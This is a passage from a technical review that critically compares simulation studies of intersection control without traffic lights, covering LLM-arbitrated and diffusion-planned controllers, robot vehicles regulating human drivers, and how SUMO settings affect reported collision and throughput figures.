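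FCFS did even worse than the fixed-time light. At low volume an average trip took 46.63 seconds, 15 seconds longer than with the light. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, FCFS delayed cars by only 8.2 seconds at 7,200 vehicles an hour, so heavy traffic alone doesn't explain the long trips.

The rule itself is the most likely cause. In the D-HAL study, the car that reaches the crossing first has priority, and a later car may go at the same time only if it has no conflict with cars ahead of it in the order. Cars do not book tiles in advance, unlike in the reservation system, so two cars whose paths touch at a single point have to cross one after the other, even if they would pass that point seconds apart. Under this rule, 84.7% of cars stopped at low volume. Dong and Guo used a similarly crude version.

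Platoons of up to eight cars had opposite effects on FCFS trip times in two studies. In the D-HAL study, they cut the average trip at low volume from 46.63 to 27.68 seconds. In *HARL*, they lengthened it from 43.86 to 48.21 seconds. Plain FCFS was also slightly faster than the fixed-time light at low volume in that study, because the light ran on a 120-second cycle at every volume. With a different cycle length, the fixed-time light was faster.

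## LIDSA: lights and signal-free control at equal shares of road capacity

A demand of 5,400 vehicles an hour can be heavy for one crossing and light for another, so engineers use the volume-to-capacity ratio, which is demand divided by the most traffic the crossing can carry. *LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) tested a controller without lights at ratios of 0.24, 0.63 and 0.94, against two kinds of traffic light and two other controllers without lights. The tested controller cut delay by 58.2%, 89.1% and 27.4%, respectively, compared with a fixed-time light. The gain was largest at the middle ratio because the controllers' real capacities were very different from the capacity used to calculate these ratios.

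### The three traffic levels

The simulated crossing has four approaches with one incoming lane each and a speed limit of 13.89 m/s (50 km/h). Lakas and colleagues take the fixed-time light as the yardstick for capacity:

$$c=\frac{g}{C}\,s\,N=\frac{30}{68}\times 1800\times 1\approx 794\ \text{vehicles an hour}$$

Here $g$ is the green time for one road, $C$ is the length of the cycle, $s$ is the flow a lane could carry on steady green, and $N$ is the number of lanes. The three ratios come from flows of 190, 500 and 750 vehicles an hour in each lane of the busier road. Each lane of the other road receives 160, 400 or 650. With 20 emergency vehicles added, the crossing receives a total of 720, 1,820 or 2,820 vehicles an hour.

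### A language model as arbiter

LIDSA uses a general-purpose large language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to decide who has priority, based on a written description of the traffic and a set of instructions. Ordinary code then turns these decisions into speeds. Lakas and colleagues did not train LIDSA by reinforcement learning or on traffic.

1. When a car comes within 400 m of the stop line, the system can include it in a request to the model. The request describes the leading car on each approach: its turn, its priority class, and how much traffic is queuing behind it.
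2. The model gives each approach a role. CLEAR means go at full speed, YIELD means let a conflicting approach go first, and SHARE means that two congested approaches both move slowly.
3. Within 200 m of the line, the code converts the roles into speeds and updates them every second. Cars behind the leader follow it at a safe distance.

The gap between 400 m and 200 m gives the model about 14 seconds to answer. Its average response took less than 2 seconds.

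A yielding car gets a speed that should bring it to the line just as the other car clears the crossing. If the car with priority is $D$ metres from the line, travels at $V$ and needs $\tau$ seconds to cross, a yielding car at distance $d$ drives at

$$v=\frac{d}{D/V+\tau}$$

Suppose the car with priority is 100 m away at full speed and needs 0.9 seconds to cross the 12 m conflict zone. A yielding car 80 m away then slows to about 9.9 m/s. A yielding car 20 m away would be assigned 2.5 m/s, which is below the 3 m/s minimum, so the code stops it until the next update.

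The system also stores the model's answers and reuses them in similar situations. In an hour of simulated traffic, it called the model about 13 times at low demand, 19 at medium and 118 at high. Nearly all decisions at medium demand came from stored answers.

It is unclear how much the language model contributes. Lakas and colleagues chose it using a test of 20 invented situations, where it answered correctly 99.3% of the time. The correct answers followed from fixed rules: emergency vehicles go first, then two equally congested approaches share, and priority class, waiting time and queue pressure settle the rest. A short program could apply the same rules without the model's errors or response time. The study did not test such a program, so its results cannot separate the model's effect from that of the rules and the speed formula.

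### Delay, throughput and waiting

The two lights are a fixed-time signal and a simplified version of SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), which switches between three timing plans depending on how busy the crossing is. AIM is a reservation manager like that of Dresner and Stone. GLOSA (green light optimal speed advisory) normally tells drivers how fast to approach a real light so that they arrive on green. Here it follows an imaginary light, and the crossing is always open. Each cell gives the results at low, medium and high demand, averaged over three one-hour runs.

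| Controller | Vehicles that finished | Average delay (s) | Average waiting (s) | Longest queue (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed light | 717 / 1,417 / 1,401 | 25.1 / 203.7 / 360.4 | 0.99 / 3.89 / 4.75 | 6.3 / 62.0 / 94.0 |
| SCATS | 716 / 1,382 / 1,431 | 24.1 / 199.2 / 344.7 | 1.01 / 11.1 / 9.70 | 6.3 / 84.7 / 104.7 |
| AIM | 717 / 1,733 / 1,707 | 15.1 / 87.2 / 287.0 | 0.00 / 0.09 / 3.90 | 0.0 / 15.3 / 93.0 |
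| GLOSA | 717 / 1,733 / 1,806 | 23.8 / 72.9 / 264.1 | 0.00 / 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.0 / 23.0 / 41.3 |
| LIDSA | 717 / 1,786 / 1,794 | 10.5 / 22.2 / 261.7 | 0.00 / 0.08 / 0.34 | 1.0 / 7.0 / 37.0 |

At low demand, about 717 vehicles finished their trips under every controller because only about 720 arrived. Any controller that keeps up with traffic will have the same throughput, however long each car waits.

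At high demand, 2,820 vehicles an hour should have arrived, but no controller got more than 1,806 across, so throughput here shows each controller's maximum. It was about 1,400 for the lights and 1,700 to 1,800 for the other three, with little difference between LIDSA and GLOSA. It leaves out the thousand or more vehicles that never finished. Lakas and colleagues attribute the limit to the flow a lane can carry, but that can't be the main cause, because 1,800 vehicles an hour is only 450 per lane, a quarter of the 1,800 they assume for a lane on steady green. The limit is more likely the shared space in the middle of the intersection.

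These capacity limits also explain why LIDSA reduces delay most at medium demand. The light could handle about 1,400 vehicles an hour and LIDSA about 1,800. Medium demand was 1,820, so LIDSA almost kept up while the light's queue grew throughout the hour. At low demand neither had much of a queue, and LIDSA could save only the time lost at red lights, 14.6 seconds per car. At high demand both were overloaded. Two controllers with different limits differ most at volumes between those limits, so the choice of test volume largely determines the reported gain.

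The ratios of demand to capacity are also unreliable. The formula gives the four lanes a capacity of 3,176 vehicles an hour, more than twice the 1,400 that the light actually let through. Against that lower figure, medium demand was about 1.3 times the light's capacity rather than 0.63. Left turns are the most likely cause of the shortfall. The formula assumes that cars flow steadily for the whole green, but each approach has a single lane and the light has no separate phase for turning left, so a car waiting for a gap in oncoming traffic blocks everyone behind it.

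The delay figures at high demand are too low for every controller, because they cover only the time that cars spent on the simulated road. The paper's average speeds show this, since a delay of 261.7 seconds on a trip of about 1,200 m implies an average speed of about 12 km/h, close to the 13.3 km/h reported for LIDSA. Four incoming lanes of 600 m hold about 320 queued cars, but more than 1,000 cars did not finish under LIDSA. Most of them must have been waiting to enter the road, and the delay figures leave out that wait.

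At high demand, LIDSA cut waiting by 93% compared with the fixed light but delay by only 27%, because waiting counts only cars that are practically at a standstill, and LIDSA makes cars crawl where a light makes them stop. Its lead over GLOSA at this demand was under 1%, which is too small to be meaningful with three runs per setting.

Average delay also does not show how delay is distributed among vehicles. At high demand, average delay was 83 seconds lower under LIDSA than under SCATS, but 7.7% of vehicles under LIDSA were delayed less than two minutes, compared with 29.1% under SCATS.

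### No collision counts

Lakas and colleagues give no data on collisions, near misses or safety distances for any controller, so the study doesn't show that LIDSA is safe. LIDSA's safety monitor divides the crossing into tiles. If two cars on conflicting paths occupy the same tile, the monitor slows the later one to 2 m/s until the tile is clear.

This check is weak because two cars may already be touching by the time they share a tile. The monitor also runs only once a second, and a car at the speed limit moves 13.9 m in that time, enough to cross the 12 m conflict zone between checks.

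Other parts of the design leave little safety margin too. The formula for yielding cars includes a safety buffer, but the experiments set it to zero. SHARE sends two conflicting streams forward together without deciding which car goes first. If the model doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the system gives CLEAR to every approach near the crossing, including conflicting ones. The model never timed out in the test, but a fallback that stopped the cars would be safer.

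### How strong were the rivals?

The fixed light used the same 68-second cycle at all three demand levels. With 4 seconds lost per phase change and 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane, Webster's formula gives cycles of about 21 seconds at low demand, 34 at medium and 77 at high, so the 68-second cycle roughly suited only the highest level. At low demand, a 25-second cycle would have cut a lone car's average wait at red from 10.6 seconds to 5.4. Retiming would have helped less at medium demand, where the light probably needed a way to keep left-turning cars from blocking their lane.

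The settings of AIM, the reservation manager, may also explain part of its gap to LIDSA at medium demand, where its delay was 87.2 seconds against 22.2. AIM booked tiles on a grid 30 m wide, although the conflict zone was only 12 m wide, so cars probably held more space than they needed. Cars could request a slot only within 60 m of the crossing, about 4 seconds away at full speed, while LIDSA could plan from 400 m. Even so, AIM had 40% less delay than the fixed light at low demand.

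### DSIP: planned paths against overloaded lights

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DSIP*, compared another controller without lights with a fixed-time light and three reinforcement learners. The reinforcement learners here (MP-Light, CoLight and AttentionLight) control the traffic lights, not the cars. DSIP itself plans the cars' movements with a diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to remove noise from examples. To plan a path, it starts from a random one and cleans it up in steps. At each step, the program also nudges the path toward the car's destination and lane, and away from other cars. The penalty for conflicts is

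$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{col}}=\sum_{b}\sum_{h}\big[\max(0,\ \rho_b-d_{b,h})\big]^2$$

where $d_{b,h}$ is the car's distance from the centre of conflict area $b$ at time $h$, and $\rho_b$ is the radius it should keep clear. The penalty is zero outside the radius and grows quickly inside it.

The diffusion model plans for one car at a time and was not trained on intersections. A search algorithm called conflict-based search coordinates the cars by comparing their paths. When two paths clash, it forbids one car from being where they clash at that time, and the model replans that car's path. The system repeats this every 0.4 seconds, with an average computing time of 7.75 milliseconds.

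Hu and colleagues tested roads with two, three and four lanes in each direction at five demand levels. Lanes going straight received 480, 600, 768, 960 or 1,200 vehicles an hour, and turning lanes received half as many. At medium demand, DSIP kept the average time loss below 15 seconds, while the time loss with traffic lights continued to rise. At the highest demand, cars under DSIP averaged 9 to 10 m/s, and cars under traffic lights averaged less than 3 m/s.

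The lights could hardly keep up with these traffic volumes. Their plan gives 40 seconds of green to straight traffic and 20 seconds to left turns on each pair of roads, so a cycle lasts at least 120 seconds. If a straight lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour on steady green, it can carry at most 600 under this plan. The five traffic levels are 0.8, 1.0, 1.28, 1.6 and 2.0 times that capacity. Changing the green times would not help, because from the middle level upward the four phases together need more time than the whole cycle.

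On an overloaded road, the measured delay depends on how long the test runs. At the middle traffic level, a straight lane receives at least 168 more cars an hour than it can release. After a 1,000-second run, about 47 cars are queuing there, and the last one will wait around 280 seconds. A run twice as long would double both figures. DSIP's much better results show that it carried more traffic than these lights could, but the size of the gap in delay means little.

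The comparison was also uneven because Hu and colleagues ran the three learned controllers with their existing settings and did not tune them for these crossings. CoLight was designed to coordinate neighbouring intersections, and a single crossing has none. The comparison also left out reservation systems. Hu and colleagues leave that test for later, explaining that many of these systems lack public code or would take substantial work to connect to SUMO.

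### DSIP's incident rate

Hu and colleagues report no collision warnings and three cases of hard braking in 450 runs. The runs add up to 125 hours of traffic, so hard braking occurred about once every 42 hours. Their estimate that more than 2 million vehicles crossed seems too high, because the total would be about 1.2 million even if every lane had received the rate for straight traffic.

A warning should have occurred whenever two vehicles came closer than 1.5 m. But the crossings without lights were of SUMO's "unregulated" type, where SUMO never registers collisions between crossing vehicles. Hu and colleagues don't say whether their warnings came from SUMO or whether they calculated the gaps themselves. If the warnings came from SUMO, the count of zero doesn't cover conflicts between crossing vehicles, the most dangerous kind.

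The simulation also left out steering errors, late braking and lost messages, because the program moved each car to its exact planned position every tenth of a second. The result therefore shows at best that the plans were free of conflicts. Hu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on performance under ideal conditions.

### What "low" and "high" mean

Several other studies describe their traffic in ways that are hard to compare. Fan and colleagues call 90 vehicles per run "high demand" but give no arrival rate. If the vehicles arrived evenly over the ten minutes that a run can last, each of the 12 incoming lanes would receive 45 an hour. If they all arrived in the first two minutes, the rate would be 225 an hour. Lifshits and colleagues place five cars near the crossing at the start and add none. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) keeps 20 vehicles in its simulation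 at all times but does not set an hourly arrival rate.

*Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses real traffic counts from six crossings in Colorado Springs. The table gives demand per incoming lane, averaged over all lanes unless noted. The last column uses the capacity of a traffic light on the same layout, assuming 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane on steady green. For the D-HAL study, it also assumes four phases and traffic spread evenly over the lanes. Only the LIDSA figures allow for the time phase changes take.

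| Study | Incoming lanes | Low / medium / high, vehicles an hour per lane | Demand relative to the light's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakas and colleagues, LIDSA | 4 | 175 / 450 / 700 | 0.24 / 0.63 / 0.94 |
| Li and colleagues, D-HAL | 12 | 450 / 600 / 750 | 1.00 / 1.33 / 1.67 |
| Li and colleagues, HARL | 8 | 450 / 900 / 1,200 | Unknown |
| Hu and colleagues, DSIP | 8, 12 or 16 | 600 / 768 / 960 in straight lanes, half that in turning lanes | 1.00 / 1.28 / 1.60 |
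| Wang and colleagues | 10 to 24 in use | 41 to 112, real counts without labels | Unknown |
| Fan and colleagues | 12 | 90 vehicles per run | Unknown |
| Lifshits and colleagues | 4 approaches | 5 vehicles per run | Unknown |
| *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* | Varies | 20 vehicles present at all times | Unknown |

The studies use "high" and "low" for different amounts of traffic. Relative to the light's capacity, "high" traffic in the LIDSA study is slightly below "low" traffic in the D-HAL and DSIP studies. In total traffic, LIDSA's high level is about 2,800 vehicles an hour, roughly half of D-HAL's low level of 5,400. Per lane, LIDSA's medium level equals the low level in both studies by Li and colleagues.

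All the simulated traffic levels that can be converted to a rate are well above the real counts. Even LIDSA's low level has more cars per lane than the busiest of the six Colorado Springs crossings. The average over lanes can be low even when one lane is crowded, and rush hours elsewhere are much busier. Still, these studies mostly test traffic heavy enough to strain the lights, and they offer little evidence about quiet crossings.

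### What a fair comparison needs

Tests should compare controllers at the same demand relative to capacity, and researchers should measure that capacity, most simply by raising demand until throughput stops growing. This would have shown that the traffic light in the LIDSA tests reached its limit at less than half the calculated capacity. Researchers also need to test several demand levels above and below each controller's limit. Yang and colleagues did this for traffic lights and first come, first served control, so their results show the traffic volume at which one overtook the other.

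The light needs retiming at every traffic level, cars that can follow each other closely, and a layout that suits the traffic, with a phase or lane for left turns where they would otherwise block the road. Learned signal controllers also need to be tuned to the crossing. Fan and colleagues retrained an existing traffic controller on their own crossing before comparing it with SIGN-MAPPO, which is a better test than running it with its old settings.

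Beating traffic lights doesn't show that a complicated controller is necessary, because any reasonable system without lights could do well at volumes where a light wastes time. The comparison should also include a strong reservation baseline that reserves only the space a car needs, accepts requests from as far away as the new controller can plan, and chooses a good order in heavy traffic. An optimizer like the one Yang and colleagues tested would be harder to beat than first come, first served.

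All controllers should also face the same arrivals, over enough runs to show random variation. Hu and colleagues ran every method on the same 30 random seeds in each setting. Lakas and colleagues used three seeds. Even with identical seeds, a controller that lets its queue reach the edge of the simulated road delays the entry of later cars, so researchers should count each car from the moment it was due to arrive.

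Finally, the studies have to measure delay in the same way. For LIDSA, Lakas and colleagues average delay over completed trips. For DSIP, Hu and colleagues average the time lost so far by the cars on the road at each moment. If all cars lose 30 seconds at a steady rate along the way, the first method gives 30 seconds and the second gives 15. DSIP's figure of less than 15 seconds at medium demand is therefore not directly comparable with LIDSA's 22.2 seconds. Researchers also need to report how many vehicles did not finish their trips and a collision count that covers crossing vehicles.

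## Robot vehicles among human drivers: replacing lights at real junction layouts

LIDSA and DSIP control every vehicle at the crossing, but many vehicles will have human drivers for a long time, and a crossing without lights would have to work for them too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, trained some of the cars to regulate the rest. A "robot vehicle" that stops at the line also holds up the human drivers behind it, so enough robot vehicles can do the job of a traffic light. In simulations of four real crossings, cars waited less than at the city's lights once the share of autonomous vehicles, called the penetration rate, reached 70%. Later studies on a network of 14 crossings often found longer waits than with lights, and one of them counted collisions.

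### Stop or go

A robot vehicle chooses Stop or Go once a second over the last 30 m before the crossing. If it chooses Go, it accelerates at its maximum of 2.6 m/s². If it chooses Stop, it brakes at $v^2/2d$, where $v$ is its speed and $d$ its distance from the crossing, which brings it to rest at the line. With the study's braking limit of 4.5 m/s², a car that first chooses Stop 30 m out can stop in time only if it is driving below about 16 m/s (59 km/h). Further out, robots drive like the simulated humans, who follow the intelligent driver model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car in front.

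The policy takes 97 numbers as input. All but one describe eight streams of traffic, one going straight and one turning left from each of four directions. For each stream, the robot gets the queue length, the average waiting time and a map of ten segments that shows which parts of the stream's path through the crossing are occupied. The last number is the robot's own distance from the crossing. Wang and colleagues leave out right turns, which in the United States usually don't have to wait for green. The robots estimate queues and waiting times from messages they send each other. Human drivers send no messages, so the estimates are too low when robots are rare.

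The learning method, Rainbow DQN, uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action, where DCL-AIM used a table. The reward for one decision is

$$r=\begin{cases}w-c & \text{if the robot chooses Go}\\ -w & \text{if it chooses Stop}\end{cases}$$

where $w$ is the average waiting time in the robot's own stream divided by 200 seconds, and $c$ is 1 if its movement conflicts with another vehicle in the crossing and 0 otherwise. On this immediate reward alone, Go beats Stop whenever the chance of a conflict is below $2w$. With an average wait of 50 seconds, the robot should accept a 50% chance of conflict. Above 100 seconds, it should go even when a conflict is certain. That would be reckless if the policy's decisions reached the road directly, but a fixed rule checks them first.

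### The conflict rule

The rule works like a safety layer:

1. If a vehicle on a conflicting stream is inside the crossing, the robot may not enter.
2. If several robots on conflicting streams reach the line and all choose Go, the one with the highest priority score enters and the others wait. The score averages waiting time and queue length.
3. Otherwise, a robot that chooses Go enters.

Eight of the 28 pairs of streams can cross at the same time, for example both straight streams on the same road, or the straight and left-turning streams from one direction. A conventional traffic light shows green to the same pairs.

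Wang and colleagues tested three learning algorithms without the rule, and none reduced waiting. They explain that conflicting decisions jam the crossing during training, which leaves the learner with little useful experience. They don't report a test of the rule without the learner. A policy that always chose Go would leave every decision to the rule, which favours streams with long queues and long waits, much as a longest-queue-first policy does. It is therefore unclear how much of the result comes from learning.

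The rule applies only to robots. If each car is a robot with probability $p$, an average of $(1-p)/p$ human drivers arrive in a lane before the next robot. That is four when 20% of cars are robots, one at 50% and about 0.1 at 90%. At low percentages, the robots therefore can't stop a stream of cars when they need to. Human drivers can also change lanes to get around a stopped robot. Wang and colleagues say this can cause congestion and deadlock when robots are rare.

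### Real counts, simulated drivers

The simulated crossings copy real ones in Colorado Springs, and the traffic follows the city's counts of how many vehicles made each turn. To check the match, Wang and colleagues used the GEH statistic, a standard measure in traffic engineering:

$$\text{GEH}=\sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

where $M$ is the simulated count and $C$ the real one. A simulated count of 120 against a real 100 gives 1.9, and engineers generally accept values below 5. The averages for the six crossings were between 1.49 and 2.34. This shows that the right number of cars made each turn, but not that the simulated drivers behaved like real ones.

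The robots trained at four of the crossings, labelled I to IV, with the lights removed. The table shows how much they cut average waiting time compared with the city's signal program. A minus sign means cars waited longer than with the lights.

| Crossing | 50% robots | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | −15.0% | 0.3% | 26.0% | 32.6% | 40.8% | 42.0% |
| II | 41.8% | 48.8% | 48.9% | 51.8% | 53.5% | 52.8% |
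| III | −40.5% | −2.8% | 2.8% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 22.3% |
| IV | −15.9% | 8.2% | 9.7% | 44.5% | 52.2% | 66.6% |

When robots made up 50% of vehicles, cars waited longer than they did with traffic lights at three of the four crossings. At the fourth, Crossing II, waits were shorter than with lights even when only 20% of vehicles were robots.

The policy also worked at intersections it had not trained on. At a real three-way junction, it outperformed the traffic lights once robots made up 40% of vehicles, and at 90% it cut waiting by about 62.5%. Three invented layouts each carried about 6,600 vehicles an hour, roughly six times the traffic at the real intersections. On these layouts, robots had to make up about 70% of vehicles to outperform the lights.

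The city's lights may have been easy to beat. At crossing I, the typical average wait with them was 46.5 seconds, although each lane in use received only about one car a minute. Waits that long in such light traffic suggest a long cycle, and a light retimed for this crossing alone would probably have done better. The measure also leaves out some delay, since it counts only the time that cars stand still within 30 m of the crossing. That stretch holds four to six cars per lane, and the total excludes slow driving and any queue farther back.

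Wang and colleagues also compared the robots with a crossing that had neither lights nor robots, and report that robots cut waiting by up to 89%. This baseline is very weak. Without robots, crossing I became congested at 200 vehicles an hour, though real drivers handle several times that volume at all-way stops. With 5% robots, there was no congestion at about 700 vehicles an hour, but Wang and colleagues count traffic as congested only when its average speed is below 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. Elsewhere in the paper, they list the real demand at crossing I as 1,157 vehicles an hour and don't explain the difference.

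Robot vehicles could be useful when traffic lights fail. In a simulated blackout at crossing I, gridlock formed within 15 minutes without robots, but no congestion formed when half of the cars were robots. The system is more fragile if the robots fail. When some of them suddenly reverted to human driving, waiting times stayed stable at crossing II, but at the other three crossings they stayed stable only at a penetration rate of 90%.

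### Learning to act like a traffic light

Wang and colleagues describe their robots as "self-organized traffic lights". Yan and Wu (2021) had earlier produced similar behaviour without a conflict rule or any reward for grouping cars. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* simulated single-lane crossings where all cars went straight. The controllers could accelerate, brake or hold speed. They received one point for every vehicle that left the network and lost five for every collision.

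The trained policies let cars through in groups, as a traffic light does. In one test, with 1,000 vehicles an hour eastbound and 700 northbound, the eastbound groups were larger. At two-way crossings, throughput was close to that of the best light Yan and Wu could find, and the policies worked best when 33% of cars were autonomous. At 10% or 15%, there were too few autonomous cars to control the traffic. Throughput was also lower at 50% and 100%, probably because up to 30 learners at once are hard to coordinate. At four-way crossings, 50% did much better than 33%.

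Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and 33% autonomous cars. The cars again formed groups, and those in opposite lanes learned to go at the same time. To test their understanding of this behaviour, the researchers wrote a simple rule by hand that works much like a traffic light. It gives each road a fixed share of time, and an autonomous car stops if it is not its road's turn or if human drivers are still crossing. The rule performed worse than the learned policy because it sometimes let cars through one at a time.

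Grouping helps because each change of direction takes time. If autonomous cars released groups of ten in the earlier two-road example, the average gap would be (9 × 2 + 4)/10 = 2.2 seconds, giving a capacity of about 1,640 vehicles an hour. The light handles 1,500 with groups of the same size, so removing it adds about 9% to capacity, and the rest comes from taking turns in groups.

In heavy traffic, cars under "signal-free" control still wait for their turn, so the possible gains are limited to shorter changeovers and turns that adapt to traffic. Adaptive lights can also adapt turns to traffic. Yan and Wu gave their lights no changeover time, so their comparison excludes any gain from shorter changeovers. They expected the best light to set the upper limit on throughput because a light can act at any moment, while autonomous cars can act only when one is near the line. They studied autonomous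 cars as a step towards controlling vehicles and lights together, not as a replacement for lights.

Human drivers may not accept being held back by another car as readily as by a red light. Yan and Wu warn that people aren't used to being "shepherded" by autonomous vehicles and might drive differently. None of these simulations include that reaction, because IDM drivers just follow the car ahead.

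### Mixing lights and robots across a network

*Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a network of 14 crossings in Colorado Springs, where robot vehicles controlled traffic at some crossings and lights controlled it at the others. The table shows the average waiting time across the network in seconds. With lights at all 14 crossings, it was 6.17 seconds.

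| Crossings run by robots | 40% robots | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.89 | 5.86 | 5.76 |
| 4 | 6.90 | 6.63 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 6.43 | 7.92 | 6.31 |
| 8 | 5.74 | 6.11 | 5.09 |
| 10 | 5.94 | 7.02 | 5.95 |

Waiting was longer than with lights alone in two of the five designs when robots made up 40% of vehicles, in three at 50% and in one at 80%. The best result was a 17.5% cut in waiting, which the paper rounds up to 20%, with robots running eight crossings at 80%. Waits at individual crossings could increase much more than the overall figures. At one crossing, the average wait rose from 3.07 to 17.47 seconds when robots ran six crossings at 50%. Liu and colleagues think the shape of the network, the routes vehicles took and the choice of crossings may explain the poor result with six crossings.

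The throughput results are puzzling. In the best design, 493 vehicles reached their destinations in the second half of a run, compared with 454 under lights, but the counts at the 14 crossings add up to 3,290 passages, down from 3,454. More of the finished trips may have been short, or the simulator, SUMO, may have moved stuck cars past crossings, as it does by default. The paper doesn't give the setting for this.

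*Origin-Destination Pattern Effects on Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the design with two robot-run crossings and changed where the traffic was going. It tested eight traffic patterns with four different shares of robot vehicles, and cars waited longer than they did with lights in 28 of the 32 combinations. The worst was a pattern dominated by two turning routes, with 25% robots, where cars waited 18.11 seconds instead of 12.51 with lights. When traffic was spread evenly over all routes, cars waited 2.22 seconds with 75% robots, slightly less than the 2.36 seconds with lights, but 5.09 seconds with 100% robots.

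Fan, Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of control remains highly feasible when traffic patterns change, but their own comparison with traffic lights suggests otherwise. The paper mostly compares the patterns with each other. Waits are shortest in evenly distributed traffic partly because any controller handles it easily, and the lights also did best there. Two robot-run crossings reduced waiting at all the rates that Liu and colleagues tabulate, so the benefit evidently depends on traffic, which a city can't keep constant.

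### Counting collisions

None of these efficiency studies gives a collision rate for the robots. Wang and colleagues counted conflicting decisions, which made up about 6% of all robot decisions when 60% of vehicles were robots and less than 3% when all were. They relied on SUMO's built-in safety checks to prevent collisions.

In December 2025, Muyang Fan, who had worked on both network studies, published *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The controller again used Rainbow DQN to choose Stop or Go for robot vehicles within 30 m of a crossing. The network had 14 crossings, and traffic lights ran those the controller did not. The table shows the percentage of the 7,897 vehicles that were in at least one collision.

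| Crossings run by robots | 20% robots | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.580 | 0.667 | 0.879 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 1.562 | 1.148 | 0.788 | 0.593 |
| 8 | 1.484 | 1.950 | 0.634 | 0.884 |
| 6 | 3.138 | 2.162 | 1.266 | 0.754 |
| 4 | 3.140 | 3.390 | 2.480 | 1.060 |
| Baseline | 6.890 | 4.430 | 3.920 | 2.820 |

Collisions generally became rarer with more robots and more robot-run crossings. Even at the lowest rate, 0.593%, about 47 of 7,897 vehicles collided in a simulated run of less than 17 minutes, which is far higher than the rate on any real road network.

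Muyang Fan concludes that robot-run crossings are substantially safer than crossings with lights, but the baseline can't support this because the paper doesn't say what it is. If it were a network with lights everywhere, its collision rate should barely depend on the number of robots, which would obey the lights like the other cars. Yet the rate falls from 6.89% to 2.82% as robots become more common. The trend across the five designs is better evidence, but interpreting it also requires knowing why cars collided at the lights, which the paper doesn't explain.

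One further experiment cut the number of vehicles to 5,911. Another kept the number at 7,897 but replaced every left turn with a trip straight ahead. The next table shows the collision rates averaged over the four penetration rates.

| Crossings run by robots | 7,897 vehicles | 5,911 vehicles | 7,897 vehicles, no left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.93% | 0.54% | 0.47% |
| 10 | 1.02% | 0.85% | 1.68% |
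| 8 | 1.24% | 1.13% | 1.03% |
| 6 | 1.83% | 1.31% | 1.78% |
| 4 | 2.52% | 1.84% | 1.28% |

With fewer vehicles, the collision rate fell in 13 of the 20 combinations of design and penetration rate. Six of the seven increases came at penetration rates of 60% and 80%. Without left turns, the collision rate fell in 14 of the 20 combinations, but with ten robot-run crossings it rose at every penetration rate. Muyang Fan suggests the effect depends on the layout of the network. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point may also be due to chance in training, since each setting had its own training run and the paper gives no measure of spread.

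The paper's printed reward function also has an error: a collision increases the score, because a negative weight multiplies a negative term. This is probably a misprint, but if the code contained the same error, training would have rewarded the robots for colliding.

Safety and efficiency did not always improve together. When 80% of vehicles were robots, eight robot-run crossings gave the shortest wait, 5.09 seconds, with a collision rate of 0.884%. With ten, the wait rose to 5.95 seconds but the collision rate fell by a third, to 0.593%. When 40% were robots, four robot-run crossings did worse on both measures, with a wait of 6.90 seconds and a collision rate of 3.39%. The waits and collision rates come from two papers whose traffic may have differed, so a proper comparison would need both measured in the same runs.

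### What SUMO records as a collision

Collision rates in SUMO depend on several settings that Muyang Fan's collision analysis doesn't report. Setting the mingap factor to zero, for example, makes SUMO count a collision only when bumpers meet, instead of whenever the gap is under 2.5 m. Some of the vehicles counted as having collided in Fan's tables may therefore never have touched another car.

SUMO's check for collisions inside the junction, which is off by default, looks for vehicles whose shapes overlap. According to a reply on the simulator's mailing list, errors in the simulated road layout, such as misplaced waiting positions, can distort the results.

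This matters most for the left-turn experiment, because a car that turns left into the path of an oncoming car hits it inside the junction. If the check was off, the experiment couldn't record the crashes that removing left turns should prevent, and the changes would come from cars getting too close on the roads before and after the junction.

The user also chooses what happens after a collision. Instead of "teleporting" the rear car, which means moving it to its next road, SUMO can remove both cars, issue a warning or do nothing. The crashed cars can also first block traffic for a set time. Jakob (2021), in *Frontal collisions never stops to warning*, a thread on the same mailing list, calls this delay, followed by removal or teleporting, the most "realistic" treatment. He adds that the newest version at the time gave one warning per collision, even if the cars stayed in contact for several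 steps. In older versions, the number of warnings could therefore exceed the number of collisions.

SUMO handles stuck cars in a similar way. If the first car in line at a junction stays below 0.1 m/s for 300 seconds, SUMO treats this as gridlock and teleports the car to the next free road on its route. If none has room, the car travels outside the visible network at the average speed of the roads it is skipping, and SUMO tries to put it back further along. The user can change the 300-second limit, turn teleporting off or have SUMO remove the stuck cars.

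An invented test shows how much these choices matter. Of 1,000 cars that approach a crossing:

- 20 collide in pairs inside it.
- 10 collide bumper to bumper on the approach, also in pairs.
- 60 come within 2.5 m of each other in pairs on the approach but never touch.
- 40 get stuck at the line for good.

The other 870 cross normally. Suppose that no event affects any other car, and that any car that reaches the far side, by whatever means, counts as having crossed.

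| Settings | Collision rate per vehicle | Passing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO's defaults | 7% | 100% |
| Only contact counts, otherwise defaults | 1% | 100% |
| Only contact counts, junction checked, crashed cars removed, teleporting of stuck cars off | 3% | 93% |
| Gaps under 2.5 m count, junction checked, crashed cars removed, teleporting of stuck cars off | 9% | 87% |

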